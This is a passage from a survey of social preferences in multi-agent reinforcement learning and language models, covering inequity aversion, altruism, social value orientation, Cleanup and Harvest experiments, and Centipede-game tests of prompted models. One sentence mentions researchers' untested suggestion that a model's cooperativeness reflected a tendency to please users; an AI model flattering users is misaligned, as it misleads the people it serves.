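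Agents can also learn to cooperate from a wider range of starting policies without any social preference. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026) describes learners that take into account how their own behaviour changes what others learn. In a stag hunt, 42.6 per cent of starting policies led to cooperation with these learners, compared with 27.0 per cent with ordinary learning.

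Peysakhovich and Lerer also warn that the advantage depends on the partner. If the partner doesn't learn, or if the game is a social dilemma that rewards defecting, the partner may exploit a prosocial agent.

### Learners that dislike inequality

Hughes and colleagues took on the harder problem of sequential social dilemmas. These are social dilemmas played out over many steps in a simulated world, where cooperation is a course of behaviour and not a single choice. The researchers gave their agents Fehr and Schmidt's inequity aversion. In a group of N agents, agent i values the rewards r at

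Uᵢ = rᵢ − [α/(N − 1)] Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − [β/(N − 1)] Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

Both sums run over the other agents. The weight α penalises being behind (envy), and β penalises being ahead (guilt). Suppose one agent in a group of five has 10 points and the rest have 6. The leader is 4 points ahead of everyone, so it loses 4β. Each of the others is 4 points behind one of the four other agents, so it loses α. Hughes and colleagues got their best results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. At those values, the leader's 10 points are worth 9.8 to it, and each other agent's 6 points are worth 1.

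The formula needs a change before it can work in a simulated world, because agents rarely earn rewards at the same moment. An agent that eats an apple would look rich for one step and equal to everyone else on the next. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare running totals that fade with time:

eₜ = d × eₜ₋₁ + rₜ

Here d is a number below 1. If d is 0.9, an apple counts as 1 point when the agent eats it, 0.9 on the next step and 0.81 on the one after. Every agent can see everyone's running total, and the penalties apply at every step.

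To see how these preferences affect behaviour, the researchers put two agents in separate rooms with buttons that moved, created or removed apples. Selfish agents never pressed them. Agents with guilt gave apples away, even when this reduced their own supply. Agents with envy removed a richer partner's apples without gaining anything.

The main experiments used groups of five agents in two worlds: Cleanup, where apples grow only if someone cleans a river, and Harvest, where apples grow back only if agents leave some uneaten. In both worlds, agents could fine each other, losing 1 point themselves and taking 50 from the target. Selfish learners did badly in both.

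| | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| **Guilt** | Large improvement when all five agents have it | Small improvement |
| **Envy** | No improvement | Large improvement, even when only one agent has it |

In Cleanup, an agent that is ahead can reduce its guilt by cleaning, which grows apples for the others. In the groups of five with guilt, two agents regularly cleaned. Guilt gives a less reliable signal in Harvest, where cooperation means holding back and the gaps between agents change quickly as apples appear and disappear. Envy works better there because an agent that has fallen behind fines those that take too much, which teaches them to take less.

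The improvement in Harvest is therefore a poor example of concern for others. An envious agent that is behind values a loss to those ahead of it, so its λ towards them is negative. It cooperates in the sense that its fines protect the apples, but each fine removes 51 points from the group, the value of 51 apples. Hughes and colleagues report that groups lost a huge number of points this way.

Guilt avoids that drawback, but it worked only when most of the group had it, because a free rider without guilt can exploit the others' cleaning.

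Hughes and colleagues also delayed the penalty for inequality until some time after the behaviour that caused it, and the benefit disappeared. This suggests that inequity aversion helps partly by giving early warning. The harm from overharvesting or neglecting the river appears slowly and is hard for learners to trace to its cause, but a gap in earnings appears at once. The static formulas in the previous section don't capture this effect.

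### Unequal agents

An inequity-averse learner treats a gap in rewards as a sign that somebody is taking too much. This goes wrong when agents differ in what they can earn. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) uses a prisoner's dilemma in which one prisoner's record adds five years to any sentence. If both cooperate, the prisoner with the record serves six years and the other serves one, a gap of five. If the prisoner with the record defects while the other cooperates, they serve five and three years respectively, a gap of two. An agent that wants to reduce the gap will therefore favour exploiting the cooperator.

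Demir and colleagues solve this by rescaling each agent's running total from 0 to 1, where 0 is the lowest value that agent has had so far and 1 is the highest. Two prisoners who cooperate then get 0.67 each, while if only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0. They also hold agents with more influence on the environment to a higher standard. In asymmetric versions of the usual simulated dilemmas, their learners began cooperating sooner than ordinary inequity-averse learners.

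### Combining altruism with fairness

Altruism and inequity aversion have opposite weaknesses. An altruist that adds up rewards doesn't mind if one agent does all the work, while an agent that only dislikes gaps is content when everyone is equally poor. A method from July 2026, Altruistic and Fairness Preference, combines the two. As Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) explain in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, it applies a standard economic formula to the rewards that agents expect in future. In its usual form, with x for an agent's own reward and y for the others', the formula is

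value = [a·xᵏ + (1 − a)·yᵏ]^(1/k)

The number a is the weight on the agent's own reward. When k is 1, the formula is a weighted sum and λ equals (1 − a)/a. Lowering k makes uneven outcomes less attractive. With a at 1/2 and k at 1, a split of 8 and 2 is worth 5, the same as an even split of 5 and 5. Lowering k to 0.2 leaves the value of the even split at 5 but reduces that of the uneven one to 4.2.

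Tests of the method mostly used pairs of agents. In the harder of two versions of Cleanup, both agents trained with the method cleaned in nine runs out of ten. With inequity-averse agents, both cleaned in two runs out of ten. Agents that learned from the pair's average reward always split into a cleaner and a free rider, and they collected less: the agents trained with the method collected about 70 per cent more.

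In these runs, each agent weighted its own reward at only 0.3. When the developers lowered this weight much further, the division of work and rewards became very unequal. In Harvest, altruism accounted for most of the improvement and the fairness setting made little difference.

Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, get a similar mixture by adding logarithms of payoffs, so that a point matters more to an agent that has little. In a prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is then an equilibrium if the weight on the other's logarithm is at least

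(log T − log R) / (log R − log S)

The requirement has the same form as the threshold against a cooperator, with logarithms in place of payoffs, but it depends on where the payoff scale starts. In Game A from the section on the prisoner's dilemma, the ordinary threshold is 2/3. Adding the same number to every payoff leaves that threshold unchanged, but the logarithmic one is 0.29 after adding 1 point and 0.55 after adding 10. A designer would have to decide what counts as a payoff of zero before deciding how much agents should care about others' payoffs.

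### Learning without seeing others' rewards

Most of these methods require each agent to read the others' rewards. A simulation can supply those rewards, but in most real settings they are private. Mohamed and colleagues point out that self-driving cars from different manufacturers have no reason to report their objectives to one another.

In their alternative, each agent learns to predict its own reward from its observation, its action and its next observation. It then applies the same model to another agent's experience to estimate what it would have earned in the other's place. The social term uses this estimate instead of the other agent's actual reward.

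During training, each agent still gets a record of everything the others observe and do, but without the rewards. After training, each acts only on its own observations.

Mohamed and colleagues use the estimates in two ways. The first, *self-referenced reward*, adds the estimated social term to the training reward, as Hughes and colleagues did with true rewards. It can also include a look-ahead, which estimates how much the other agent is about to earn. With the look-ahead, an agent that has just cleaned the river no longer seems to be doing badly, because apples will soon grow for it.

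*Self-referenced advantage* changes how much credit each action gets without changing the reward. Ordinarily, the algorithm makes an action more likely if the agent then does better than expected. In this variant, it also does so if the other agents do better than the agent's own model predicted.

The researchers tried both variants with benevolence (valuing the others' average reward), inequity aversion and SVO. After choosing settings in trial runs, they trained each kind of learner eight more times in each of three environments.

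#### Who pays to open the door

In the simplest environment, Escape Room, three of five agents must pull a lever at the same time, losing 1 point each, to open a door. The other two can then leave and get 10 points each, so the group can earn at most 17. Selfish learners earned about zero because pulling the lever benefits only other agents. Inequity-averse agents with estimated rewards and the look-ahead reached 17, and benevolent agents using the credit variant averaged 15.7.

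But the same three agents took the loss in every episode. Each ended at −1, slightly worse than if everyone had remained selfish. Mohamed and colleagues then gave agents a record of past earnings and reduced the training reward of those who had been ahead. One inequity-averse group with this record averaged 13.1 points, and its poorest agent gained 1.3 per episode. Sharing the loss lowered the total because the agents had no way to agree whose turn it was. Each agent pulled the lever at the first step about 35 per cent of the time, and exactly three did so in only 18 per cent of episodes, as expected if they chose independently.

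#### The worst-off agent in Cleanup and Commons Harvest

The next table gives each group's collective return, which is the sum of its agents' rewards, and the return of its poorest agent. Cleanup had five agents, and Commons Harvest, a version of Harvest, had seven.

| Learner | Cleanup: collective return | Cleanup: poorest agent | Commons Harvest: collective return | Commons Harvest: poorest agent |
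|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 248 | 5 | 211 | 28 |
| Benevolent, true rewards | 1,530 | 0 | 657 | 1 |
| Benevolent, estimates used for credit | 1,286 | 83 | 416 | 9 |
| Inequity-averse, true rewards | 964 | 96 | −1,935 | −771 |
| Inequity-averse, estimates in the reward, with look-ahead | 1,353 | 252 | 271 | 0 |

In Cleanup, benevolent agents that saw true rewards collected the most on average, but the two poorest did 96 per cent of the cleaning and the poorest got nothing. Inequity-averse agents that used estimated rewards collected about 12 per cent less but shared the work and the apples almost equally. The poorest of them got 252 apples, compared with 271 for an equal share.

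These agents also did much better than inequity-averse agents that saw true rewards, but this doesn't show that hiding rewards helps, because the agents in the last row had the look-ahead and those in the row above did not. Without the look-ahead, agents with estimated rewards produced only about half as much. Estimates also don't guarantee a fair division. When benevolent agents added the estimates to the reward instead of using them for credit, the collective return was 1,512 and the poorest agent again got nothing.

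Commons Harvest is the exception to the finding that estimates can replace true rewards. Benevolent agents with true rewards collected 657 apples there, compared with 416 for those with estimates. The estimates were weakest in this game because the reward model used image features that the agent had learned for another purpose, and because the 50-point fines dominated what the model learned. But one agent took about 560 of the 657 apples, so the others gained little from the higher total. Inequity aversion with true rewards led to ruinous exchanges of fines in some runs.

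A control condition raises doubts about how much concern for others contributed in this game. Mohamed and colleagues rescaled each agent's own reward without adding a term for the other agents' rewards. These agents collected 302 apples. The uncertainty range for that total overlaps with the range for the benevolent agents' 416, so some of the benevolent agents' gain over selfish ones may come from a change in the size of the training signal. The poorest agent in the control condition got 31 apples, more than with any social preference, so a fairly equal outcome in Commons Harvest is no evidence that agents cared about equality.

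#### A narrower view and different values

In those experiments, every agent could see the whole map. When Mohamed and colleagues limited each agent's view to a small window, benevolent agents using the credit variant collected about as much in Cleanup as before, but the inequity-averse agents that had shared fairly now collected nothing. Their estimates of others' rewards were still accurate, but the look-ahead misjudged positions when the agents had not seen the view from there. The look-ahead had made fair sharing possible when agents saw the whole map, but it prevented cooperation when their view was limited. Adding it to agents given others' true rewards also reduced their return to nothing.

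The method also assumes that the same events reward every agent equally. To test this, the researchers made apples worth 2 points to two of the five agents in Cleanup. An agent then misjudges the others' rewards, because it values their apples as if it had eaten them itself. Even so, the lowest-scoring agent scored higher with estimated rewards than with true ones: 101 against 1 under benevolence, 224 against 117 under inequity aversion, and 121 against 16 under SVO.

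This is a mild test, because even the agents that could see the difference in value did not act on it, so those that could not see it lost nothing. Whether or not agents could see true rewards, the two that valued apples more ate about as many as the others and got about twice the return. An agent that judges everyone by its own values is also in effect counting apples, which removes the difference in scale much as Demir and colleagues' adjustment does. Mohamed and colleagues leave open the harder case in which different events reward different agents, where an agent's own experience may not help it judge how another is doing.

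## Mixed populations in two simulated commons

Most of the learners described so far trained in groups that shared one social preference. People differ in how much they care about others, and McKee and colleagues tested whether artificial agents would benefit from differing too. They modeled their reward function on Kelley and Thibaut's given and effective matrices and gave each agent its own SVO. They concluded that populations with varied preferences outperform uniform ones, but their experiments changed the agents' average concern for others as well as its variation, and the average explains most of the results.

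### HarvestPatch and Cleanup

In both of McKee and colleagues' games, five agents share a small grid world for 1,000 steps. An agent earns 1 point for each apple it eats and sees only the area around it. Agents can also fine each other under the same rules as in Hughes and colleagues' experiments.

HarvestPatch is a version of Harvest with apples in separate patches. An eaten apple grows back faster when more apples remain in its patch. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (McKee, Leibo and colleagues, 2021) describes a later version in which an empty spot has a 2.5 per cent chance of regrowing at each step if at least three apples remain, 0.5 per cent if two remain and 0.1 per cent if one remains. The average wait therefore rises from 40 steps to 200 and then to 1,000, the length of an episode. Once an agent eats the last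 apple, the patch stays empty until the episode ends. The group does best if everyone leaves last apples alone, but an agent that takes one gains a point immediately, and an agent that leaves one may lose it to a neighbour.

In Cleanup, the apples in the orchard stop growing once pollution in the river passes a certain level. Agents can clean only at close range, so a cleaner has to leave the orchard and give up apples that others will eat.

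The reason to defect differs between the games. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduced faster versions of many such games for up to seven agents and measured their incentives by mixing cooperative and selfish agents. In its open version of Harvest, a single selfish agent severely reduced everyone else's earnings, but an agent did better by cooperating if all the others cooperated. The main reason to defect is therefore fear that others will, as in the stag hunt. In its version of Cleanup, apples grew only if at least three agents cooperated, but once enough others did, an agent earned more by staying in the orchard, so the reason to defect is greed, as in Chicken.

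### Rewarding a target angle

McKee and colleagues' agents compare their own reward with the average reward of the other group members:

reward angle = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

training reward = own reward − w × |target angle − reward angle|

The target angle is the agent's SVO, and w sets how much it matters. As with the inequity-averse learners, the reward angle is calculated from running totals of rewards that fade with time. If an agent's total is 10 and the others average 4, the reward angle is 22°. An agent with a target of 45° is 23° short, and an altruist with a target of 90° is 68° short. Either can close the gap by helping the others earn more or by earning less itself.

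This formula differs from a weighted sum of rewards, although both use an angle. Under a weighted sum, an agent at 45° values the others' average reward as much as its own, so it gains when everyone's income doubles. The reward angle depends only on the ratio between incomes. It is 45° whether everyone has 2 apples or everyone has 20, so an agent with that target incurs no penalty either way. The penalty therefore gives the agent no reason to clean a river to make an equal group richer, and the agent resembles an inequity-averse learner more than one that maximises the total.

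An agent with a target of 0° isn't simply selfish either, because it is penalized whenever the others earn anything. Guo and colleagues' results suggest this penalty can matter a great deal. In one of their games, some mushrooms reward only the agent that eats them and others reward the group. Ordinary selfish learners earned 232 points, while learners with a 0° target earned 6.

Another difficulty is that the agents in a group can't all meet targets above 45° at once. An agent with a target of 75° avoids a penalty only when the others earn, on average, 3.7 times as much as it does. If five agents all have that target and share the apples equally, each falls 30° short.

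### What the populations earned

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at random for each episode, so no agent could rely on having the same partners. For each game, they trained 12 uniform populations, four each with targets of 0°, 45° and 90°.

They also trained 80 mixed populations per game, drawing each agent's target from a bell curve. The curves had five averages, from 15° to 75°, and four standard deviations, from 5.6° to 11.3°, with four populations for each of the 20 combinations.

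These mixtures were fairly narrow. Even with an average of 75° and the widest spread, fewer than one agent in 200 would have a target below 45°. The best mixed populations therefore combined stronger and weaker altruists, with almost no selfish members.

| Population | HarvestPatch: collective return | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: collective return | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
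| Uniform, 0° | 587.6 | 0.90 | −9.9 | 0.16 |
| Uniform, 45° | 665.9 | 0.97 | 1.1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform, 90° | 1,552.7 | 0.29 | 563.8 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 15° | 553.4 | 0.90 | −0.1 | 0.34 |
| Mixed, average 30° | 658.7 | 0.94 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764.1 | 0.95 | 6.3 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 60° | 860.9 | 0.91 | 318.5 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,167.9 | 0.76 | 1,938.5 | 0.87 |

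The collective returns seem to be the sum of all 30 agents' average episode scores, because dividing them by 30 gives numbers close to the medians that McKee and colleagues report. If so, agents in the best Cleanup populations earned about 65 points each per episode.

In Cleanup, mixed populations averaging 75° earned more than three times as much as uniform altruists, while those averaging 45° or less earned almost nothing. Returns at 60° varied widely, with a standard deviation (335) larger than the mean. In HarvestPatch, the uniform altruists earned the most.

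### How altruists divided the work

The equality score is 1 when all agents earn the same and 0 when one agent earns everything. It means little in the Cleanup populations that earned almost nothing, but it shows that earnings were unequal among the uniform altruists. Their score of 0.41 is what a population would get if about 12 of its 30 agents shared all the apples equally and the other 18 got none.

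McKee and colleagues attribute the inequality to a conflict between the altruists' targets. Each agent's target is for the others to earn more than it does, but some agents have to eat the apples. Most agents learned to serve the group, while a few specialised in collecting, although this took them further from their own targets. This is a large-scale version of the problem with mutual altruism that Kelley and Thibaut described.

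Specialization hurts groups when partners change. If 12 agents always collected and 18 always cleaned, nearly a third of randomly drawn groups would contain at most one collector, and much of the cleaning would be wasted. Specialization probably does less harm in HarvestPatch, where agents can help the group by leaving apples alone. A few harvesters can then eat many apples without emptying the patches, which may be why uniform altruists earned so much there despite an equality score of only 0.29.

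The same split appears in other experiments. Kim and Sycara (2025), in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, note that some agents in Cleanup often specialise in cleaning, and that training on the collective return makes this worse. When Xu and colleagues trained seven agents to maximise total welfare in Cleanup, only two learned to harvest. The group ate about 40 apples per episode and scored about 0.2 for equality on McKee and colleagues' scale.

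Both teams found remedies that treat all agents alike. When Xu and colleagues had all seven agents maximise the sum of the logarithms of everyone's expected rewards, the group ate about 120 apples, and each agent got a similar share.

Kim and Sycara's method applies when a change to an agent's policy would help the agent but hurt the group, or the reverse. It favours the agent's own return or the group average, whichever is lower, and removes the part of the change that would reduce the other. An agent that has been cleaning for everyone else therefore starts to learn more from its own reward. This means mixed preferences are not the only way to avoid a split between cleaners and collectors.

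To study mixed populations, McKee and colleagues chose one successful population for each game, each with an average target of 75° and a standard deviation of 7.5°, and recorded 100 episodes. In HarvestPatch, agents with higher targets ate the last apple in a patch less often and stayed farther from other agents, which reduced the pressure on each patch.

In Cleanup, agents with higher targets removed more pollution, about 17 more units per episode for every extra 10°. They were also more likely to leave for the river while they could still see apples. Two agents whose targets were 10° apart ended up with reward angles about 21° apart. The mixed population therefore still divided the work, but much less rigidly than the uniform altruists did.

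These observations show that the targets influenced behaviour as intended. McKee and colleagues examined only one population per game and chose it from those that had done well, so the observations can't show that variety made the populations successful.

### Did diversity do the work?

McKee and colleagues' main evidence for diversity is a comparison of median earnings. They turned to the median after finding that collective returns could be high even when individual returns were very unequal.

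| | Uniform populations | Mixed populations | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **HarvestPatch, median return** | 15.8 | 27.8 | Below 0.001 |
| **Cleanup, median return** | 4.2 | 14.4 | 0.020 |

The comparison pools populations with very different average targets. No uniform population had a target of 75°, where the mixed ones did best, and no mixed population averaged 90°, where the altruists split into servers and collectors. The two sets' equal overall average of 45° doesn't make the comparison fair, because earnings don't rise steadily with the target. In Cleanup, for example, nearly all of the mixed populations' earnings came from those averaging 60° or 75°.

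The two kinds of population can be compared directly only at 45°. At that angle, mixed populations earned 98 points more in HarvestPatch, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.15, if the published standard deviations describe variation between populations). The difference in Cleanup is only 5 points among 30 agents, though it is less likely to be due to chance (p is about 0.02).

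McKee and colleagues also tested whether the amount of spread mattered among the mixed populations. In HarvestPatch, greater spread went with slightly higher median earnings when the average target was high, a statistically significant interaction (p = 0.030). The interaction was not significant in Cleanup (p = 0.30), which is a problem for the diversity argument because Cleanup is where the best mixed populations greatly outperformed uniform altruists. But the test was not strong, since the standard deviations covered a narrow range and a small amount of variety might be enough to prevent the split.

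#### Uniform groups at intermediate angles

Guo and colleagues provide some of the missing comparisons. They used McKee and colleagues' formula with uniform groups at five angles.

| Target angle | Cleanup: return | Open Harvest: return |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.02 | 80 |
| 22.5° | 0.06 | 69 |
| 45° | 51 | 68 |
| 67.5° | 1,060 | 238 |
| 90° | 1,411 | 255 |

In Cleanup, uniform groups' returns made the same jump, from very low at 45° to high at larger angles, so the jump doesn't require agents to differ. The totals aren't directly comparable with McKee and colleagues', because Guo and colleagues trained a single group of seven with a different learning algorithm and a w of 0.5. Since the group wasn't drawn from a larger population, specialised cleaners would always have had the same collectors beside them. This could explain why 90° gave the highest return here, whereas McKee and colleagues'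 uniform altruists did much worse than their mixed populations at 75°. Guo and colleagues don't report how equally the agents shared the apples in these runs.

They did find a decline at very high levels of concern for others when they used a weighted sum instead of a target angle. In these runs, agents exchanged part of their rewards, so that each valued a point for any other agent λ times as much as a point for itself. With seven agents, this is equivalent to an SVO angle of arctan(6λ), where the angle is defined over an agent's own reward and the average reward of the others.

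| λ | Equivalent angle | Cleanup: return | Open Harvest: return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 0 | 67 |
| 1/4 | 56° | 1,260 | 70 |
| 1/2 | 72° | 1,780 | 283 |
| 3/4 | 77° | 1,310 | 393 |
| 1 | 81° | 970 | 420 |

Although every agent had the same preference, returns in Cleanup peaked at an angle close to that of McKee and colleagues' best mixed populations. Guo and colleagues suggest that returns fell beyond that angle because a fully shared reward is hard to learn from. In Harvest, returns kept rising with concern for others. This difference between the games matches McKee and colleagues' populations, where the strongest altruists collected the most in HarvestPatch but not in Cleanup.

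The simplest reading is that Cleanup rewards strong but incomplete concern for others, whether or not agents differ. Variety may still bring an extra benefit, especially when agents keep changing partners. To test this, researchers could train uniform populations at 75° in McKee and colleagues' original setting and compare their total and median earnings with those of the mixed populations.

Other researchers have nevertheless repeated the stronger claim. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) cites the 2020 experiments as showing that groups with varied social preferences cooperate more effectively in Cleanup than uniform groups. That claim is true of the averages but omits the difference in orientation.

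#### Changing the spread but not the average

The 2021 follow-up by McKee and colleagues included a better-matched comparison in HarvestPatch. In some populations, all four agents had a target of 45°, while in others the four targets were 0°, 30°, 60° and 90°, which also average 45°. The researchers measured how often two agents would choose different actions in the same situation. This was 0.30 in the uniform populations, the same as among agents with no SVO, and 0.37 in the varied ones. Varied targets produced more varied behaviour, but the researchers didn't report whether they also produced higher earnings.

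In the same game, they compared populations of one, two, four and eight agents without any SVO. Behaviour was more varied in larger populations, with the measure rising from 0 to 0.49, but earnings were no higher. Agents earned an average of 192 points in populations of one and 184 in populations of eight, a difference well within chance variation. Varied behaviour alone evidently does not raise earnings in HarvestPatch, though variety in preferences could have a different effect.

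*Learning in Multi-Objective Public Goods Games with Non-Linear Utilities* (2024) reports a clearer benefit from a spread of preferences. Its agents were risk-neutral on average, and the more their attitudes to risk differed, the more they cooperated overall. Risk preferences are not social preferences, but the result shows that spread can affect cooperation when the average preference stays the same.

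Spread can have this effect even if agents gain nothing from meeting different partners. Suppose agents in Cleanup start cleaning only if their target is above 70°. In a population averaging 60°, about 4 per cent of agents would be above 70° with McKee and colleagues' narrowest spread and about 19 per cent with their widest, so the wider spread would produce more cleaners. In a population averaging 80°, the wider spread would instead leave more agents below 70°. If this is how spread works, designers could get the same benefit by raising everyone's target.

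### Training with varied partners

McKee and colleagues also described the policies learned in mixed populations as more general. Median earnings are only indirect evidence of this, because the agents earned them while playing with others from their own population. A stricter test is to measure how well training with varied partners prepares an agent to play with unfamiliar ones.

Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023) ran such a test in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. They used a weighted sum in which an agent's own reward is multiplied by the cosine of its angle and the others' average reward by the sine. In three of their games, two agents walk around collecting green "cooperate" tokens and red "defect" tokens. When they meet, they receive payoffs from a stag hunt, Chicken or the prisoner's dilemma, depending on the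 mix of tokens each one holds.

The researchers trained four agents together, with angles of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°. In all three games, these agents ended up with clearly different mixes of tokens, while four selfish agents trained the same way ended up with similar mixes. The result extended to a five-agent mushroom game like Guo and colleagues'. Agents with low angles mostly ate mushrooms that rewarded only the eater, and some ate mushrooms that destroyed others. Agents with high angles ate more of the mushrooms that rewarded the group.

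Madhushani and colleagues then froze these agents' policies and trained a new, selfish learner to do as well as possible with them. For comparison, they trained another learner with selfish partners. They tested both learners with unfamiliar partners, including some that always cooperated, some that always defected and some that copied the learner's last move. Scores run from 0 for the worst agent in each test to 1 for the best.

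| Game | Learner trained with varied partners | Learner trained with selfish partners | Selfish agent without this extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 0.876 | 0.856 | 0.850 |
| Chicken | 0.696 | 0.745 | 0.723 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.738 | 0.777 | 0.754 |
| Mushrooms | 0.619 | 0.612 | 0.660 |

Training with varied partners gave the learner a small advantage in the stag hunt and little or none elsewhere. The stag hunt advantage is uncertain because it comes from three training runs and the scores have no error ranges. It also reversed when training included earlier, less skilled versions of the partners. The learner with varied partners then scored 0.830, compared with 0.847 for the learner with selfish partners.

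The learners' behaviour shows why the benefit depends on the game. Selfish partners in the stag hunt always defected, so a learner trained with them had no reason to cooperate. With varied partners, the learner came to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. In Chicken, it learned to do the opposite, giving way to defectors and exploiting cooperators.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the learner defected whatever its partner did. The game used the payoffs of Game A from the section on the prisoner's dilemma, where an agent's best choice depends on what its partner does only if the agent's angle is between about 14° and 34°. The four partners' angles were well outside that range, and each partner learned either always to cooperate or always to defect. None of them rewarded cooperation or punished defection, so the selfish learner always earned more by defecting. It then did badly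 with unfamiliar partners that responded to its choices.

A population whose members vary in concern may therefore still lack the partners a learner needs. In a prisoner's dilemma, a selfish agent has to meet conditional cooperators before it can learn that cooperating benefits it. Agents with very high or very low concern weights don't provide that experience, however much their weights differ.

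### A lone cooperator

Differences between agents also matter when only some of them are willing to cooperate. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models in versions of Cleanup and Harvest with hidden rules that the models had to discover, such as which combinations of tools removed which kinds of waste. It did not give the models an SVO. Each team played five rounds under the same rules and could keep notes between rounds.

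In Cleanup, teams of five copies of the same model came to rely on fewer and fewer agents to do the cleaning. A group can therefore develop an unequal division of work even when its members start out identical and nobody has trained them to be altruistic. In Harvest, every team eventually used up the apples.

The researchers also formed teams from five different models. In Cleanup, one cooperative agent could keep the apples growing, though it earned less as a result. In Harvest, one cooperative agent couldn't stop the others from exhausting the supply. An agent that cleans can make up for others who don't, but the others can still take any apples it leaves uneaten.

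## Language models given a social value orientation

A designer can write λ directly into a simulated learner's reward. With a language model, the simplest method is to describe the preference in the prompt, the text the model reads before it answers. The designer can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples. Neither prompting nor fine-tuning guarantees that the model will act on the preference.

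An early test, *Heterogeneous Value Alignment Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023), assigned social values to models and scored them with the slider measure. A harder test is whether an assigned value carries over to a different task. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments*, Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen (2025) gave five Gemini 1.5 agents SVO angles from −15° to 60° and had them play a game about running a settlement on Mars. The agent at −15° spent about 3 blocks of time a round on shared upkeep and averaged 10 points, while the agent at 60° spent 7 blocks and averaged 4 points. The settlement survived in 81 per cent of games, more often than in recent games with people. The researchers suggest that the models may have a built-in prosociality that prompts cannot fully override, but they had no human players with known SVO scores for comparison.

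### A six-step game with two endings

Saponara, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) collected such human data in *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour*. They used the Centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing to take or pass. Taking ends the game and gives that player three-quarters of the pot. The pot starts at 40 points and grows by 40 at each step.

| Game ends when | A's payoff | B's payoff |
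|---|---|---|
| A takes at step 1 | 30 | 10 |
| B takes at step 2 | 20 | 60 |
| A takes at step 3 | 90 | 30 |
| B takes at step 4 | 40 | 120 |
| A takes at step 5 | 150 | 50 |
| B takes at step 6 | 60 | 180 |
| B passes at step 6 | 0 or 140 | 0 or 140 |

Passing at the last step leaves both players with nothing in the zero-end version and gives them 140 each in the fair-end version. A selfish B takes at step 6 in both versions. A selfish A who expects this takes at step 5, to get 150 instead of 60. The same reasoning applies at every earlier step, so the game ends at step 1 with 30 points for A and 10 for B, although both would have earned more at step 3 or later.

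Concern for the other player changes the result. The next table shows where the game ends if both players have the same λ, both know it and neither makes mistakes.

| λ of both players | Zero-end game | Fair-end game |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | Step 1 | Step 1 |
| 0.2 to 0.43 | Step 2 | Step 2 |
| 0.43 to 0.5 | Step 3 | Step 3 |
| 0.5 to 0.69 | Step 3, 4 or 5 | Equal split |
| Above 0.69 | Step 6 | Equal split |

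The fair ending should therefore matter only to players with λ of at least 1/2, an SVO angle of about 27°.

In the experiment, 164 people played the zero-end game and 162 played the fair-end game. All completed the slider measure first and then played two rounds with different partners. Zero-end games most often stopped at the second or third step, while fair-end games tended to stop very early or continue to the end. The researchers estimate that the fair ending raised the chance of reaching the final outcome from under 1 per cent to about 25 per cent.

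SVO had a modest effect. Games between two people with prosocial scores ended at step 3.4 on average, compared with 2.9 for two people without them.

Saponara and colleagues also fitted a model in which players choose partly at random and give the other's payoff a fixed weight, equivalent to λ. The best-fitting weight was 0.1 in the zero-end game and 0.4 in the fair-end game. A lasting concern for others should not quadruple when the payoffs at the end of the game change, so the weight probably also reflects something else, such as a liking for equal splits or greater trust that the partner will pass.

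Earlier research on the game is also mixed. Krockow, Colman and Pulford (2016) reviewed the experiments and concluded that concern for others, together with reasoning about what is best for the pair, explains cooperation best. But *Social Centipedes* reports that people continued longer with members of another group than with members of their own. It attributes this to people finding their own group more predictable, which makes them more often sure that their partner is about to stop.

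### Eight models before and after instruction

*Social Value Induction and Cooperation in the Centipede Game* (Pulford, Krockow and colleagues, 2016) studied how people play this game when an experimenter gives them a social value orientation. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026) did the same with eight language models: four from OpenAI's GPT-5 series, two Qwen3.5 models, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 4. The models answered without first reasoning in writing. At each of the six steps, the researchers recorded the probability that the model would choose to take.

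In the prompt, they told the model either that it was a participant and should choose what it preferred, or that it was an expert predicting what a participant would choose.

Without an assigned SVO, the models differed widely. GPT-5.4 Nano, the smaller Qwen model and Gemma took at almost every step. GPT-5.1 always passed in the fair-end game, and in the zero-end game it became likely to take only in the second half. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released less than six months later, always took from the third step on. The researchers suggest that OpenAI may have been correcting a tendency to please users, but they did not test this. A developer who relied on GPT-5.1 to cooperate would have lost that cooperation by upgrading to GPT-5.4.

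Most models also behaved much the same in both games, whereas people responded strongly to the fair ending.

The researchers then assigned each model the SVOs of real participants, who had given 56 different sets of slider answers. For each set, the prompt listed the six choices, the resulting angle and its category, with an instruction to act accordingly. The researchers averaged the results, giving more weight to the sets that more participants had chosen.

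They measured distance from human behaviour as the average gap between the model's probability of taking and the human rate at each step.

| | Zero-end game | Fair-end game |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance by default | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Average distance with assigned SVO | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Average reduction across models | 25% | 36% |

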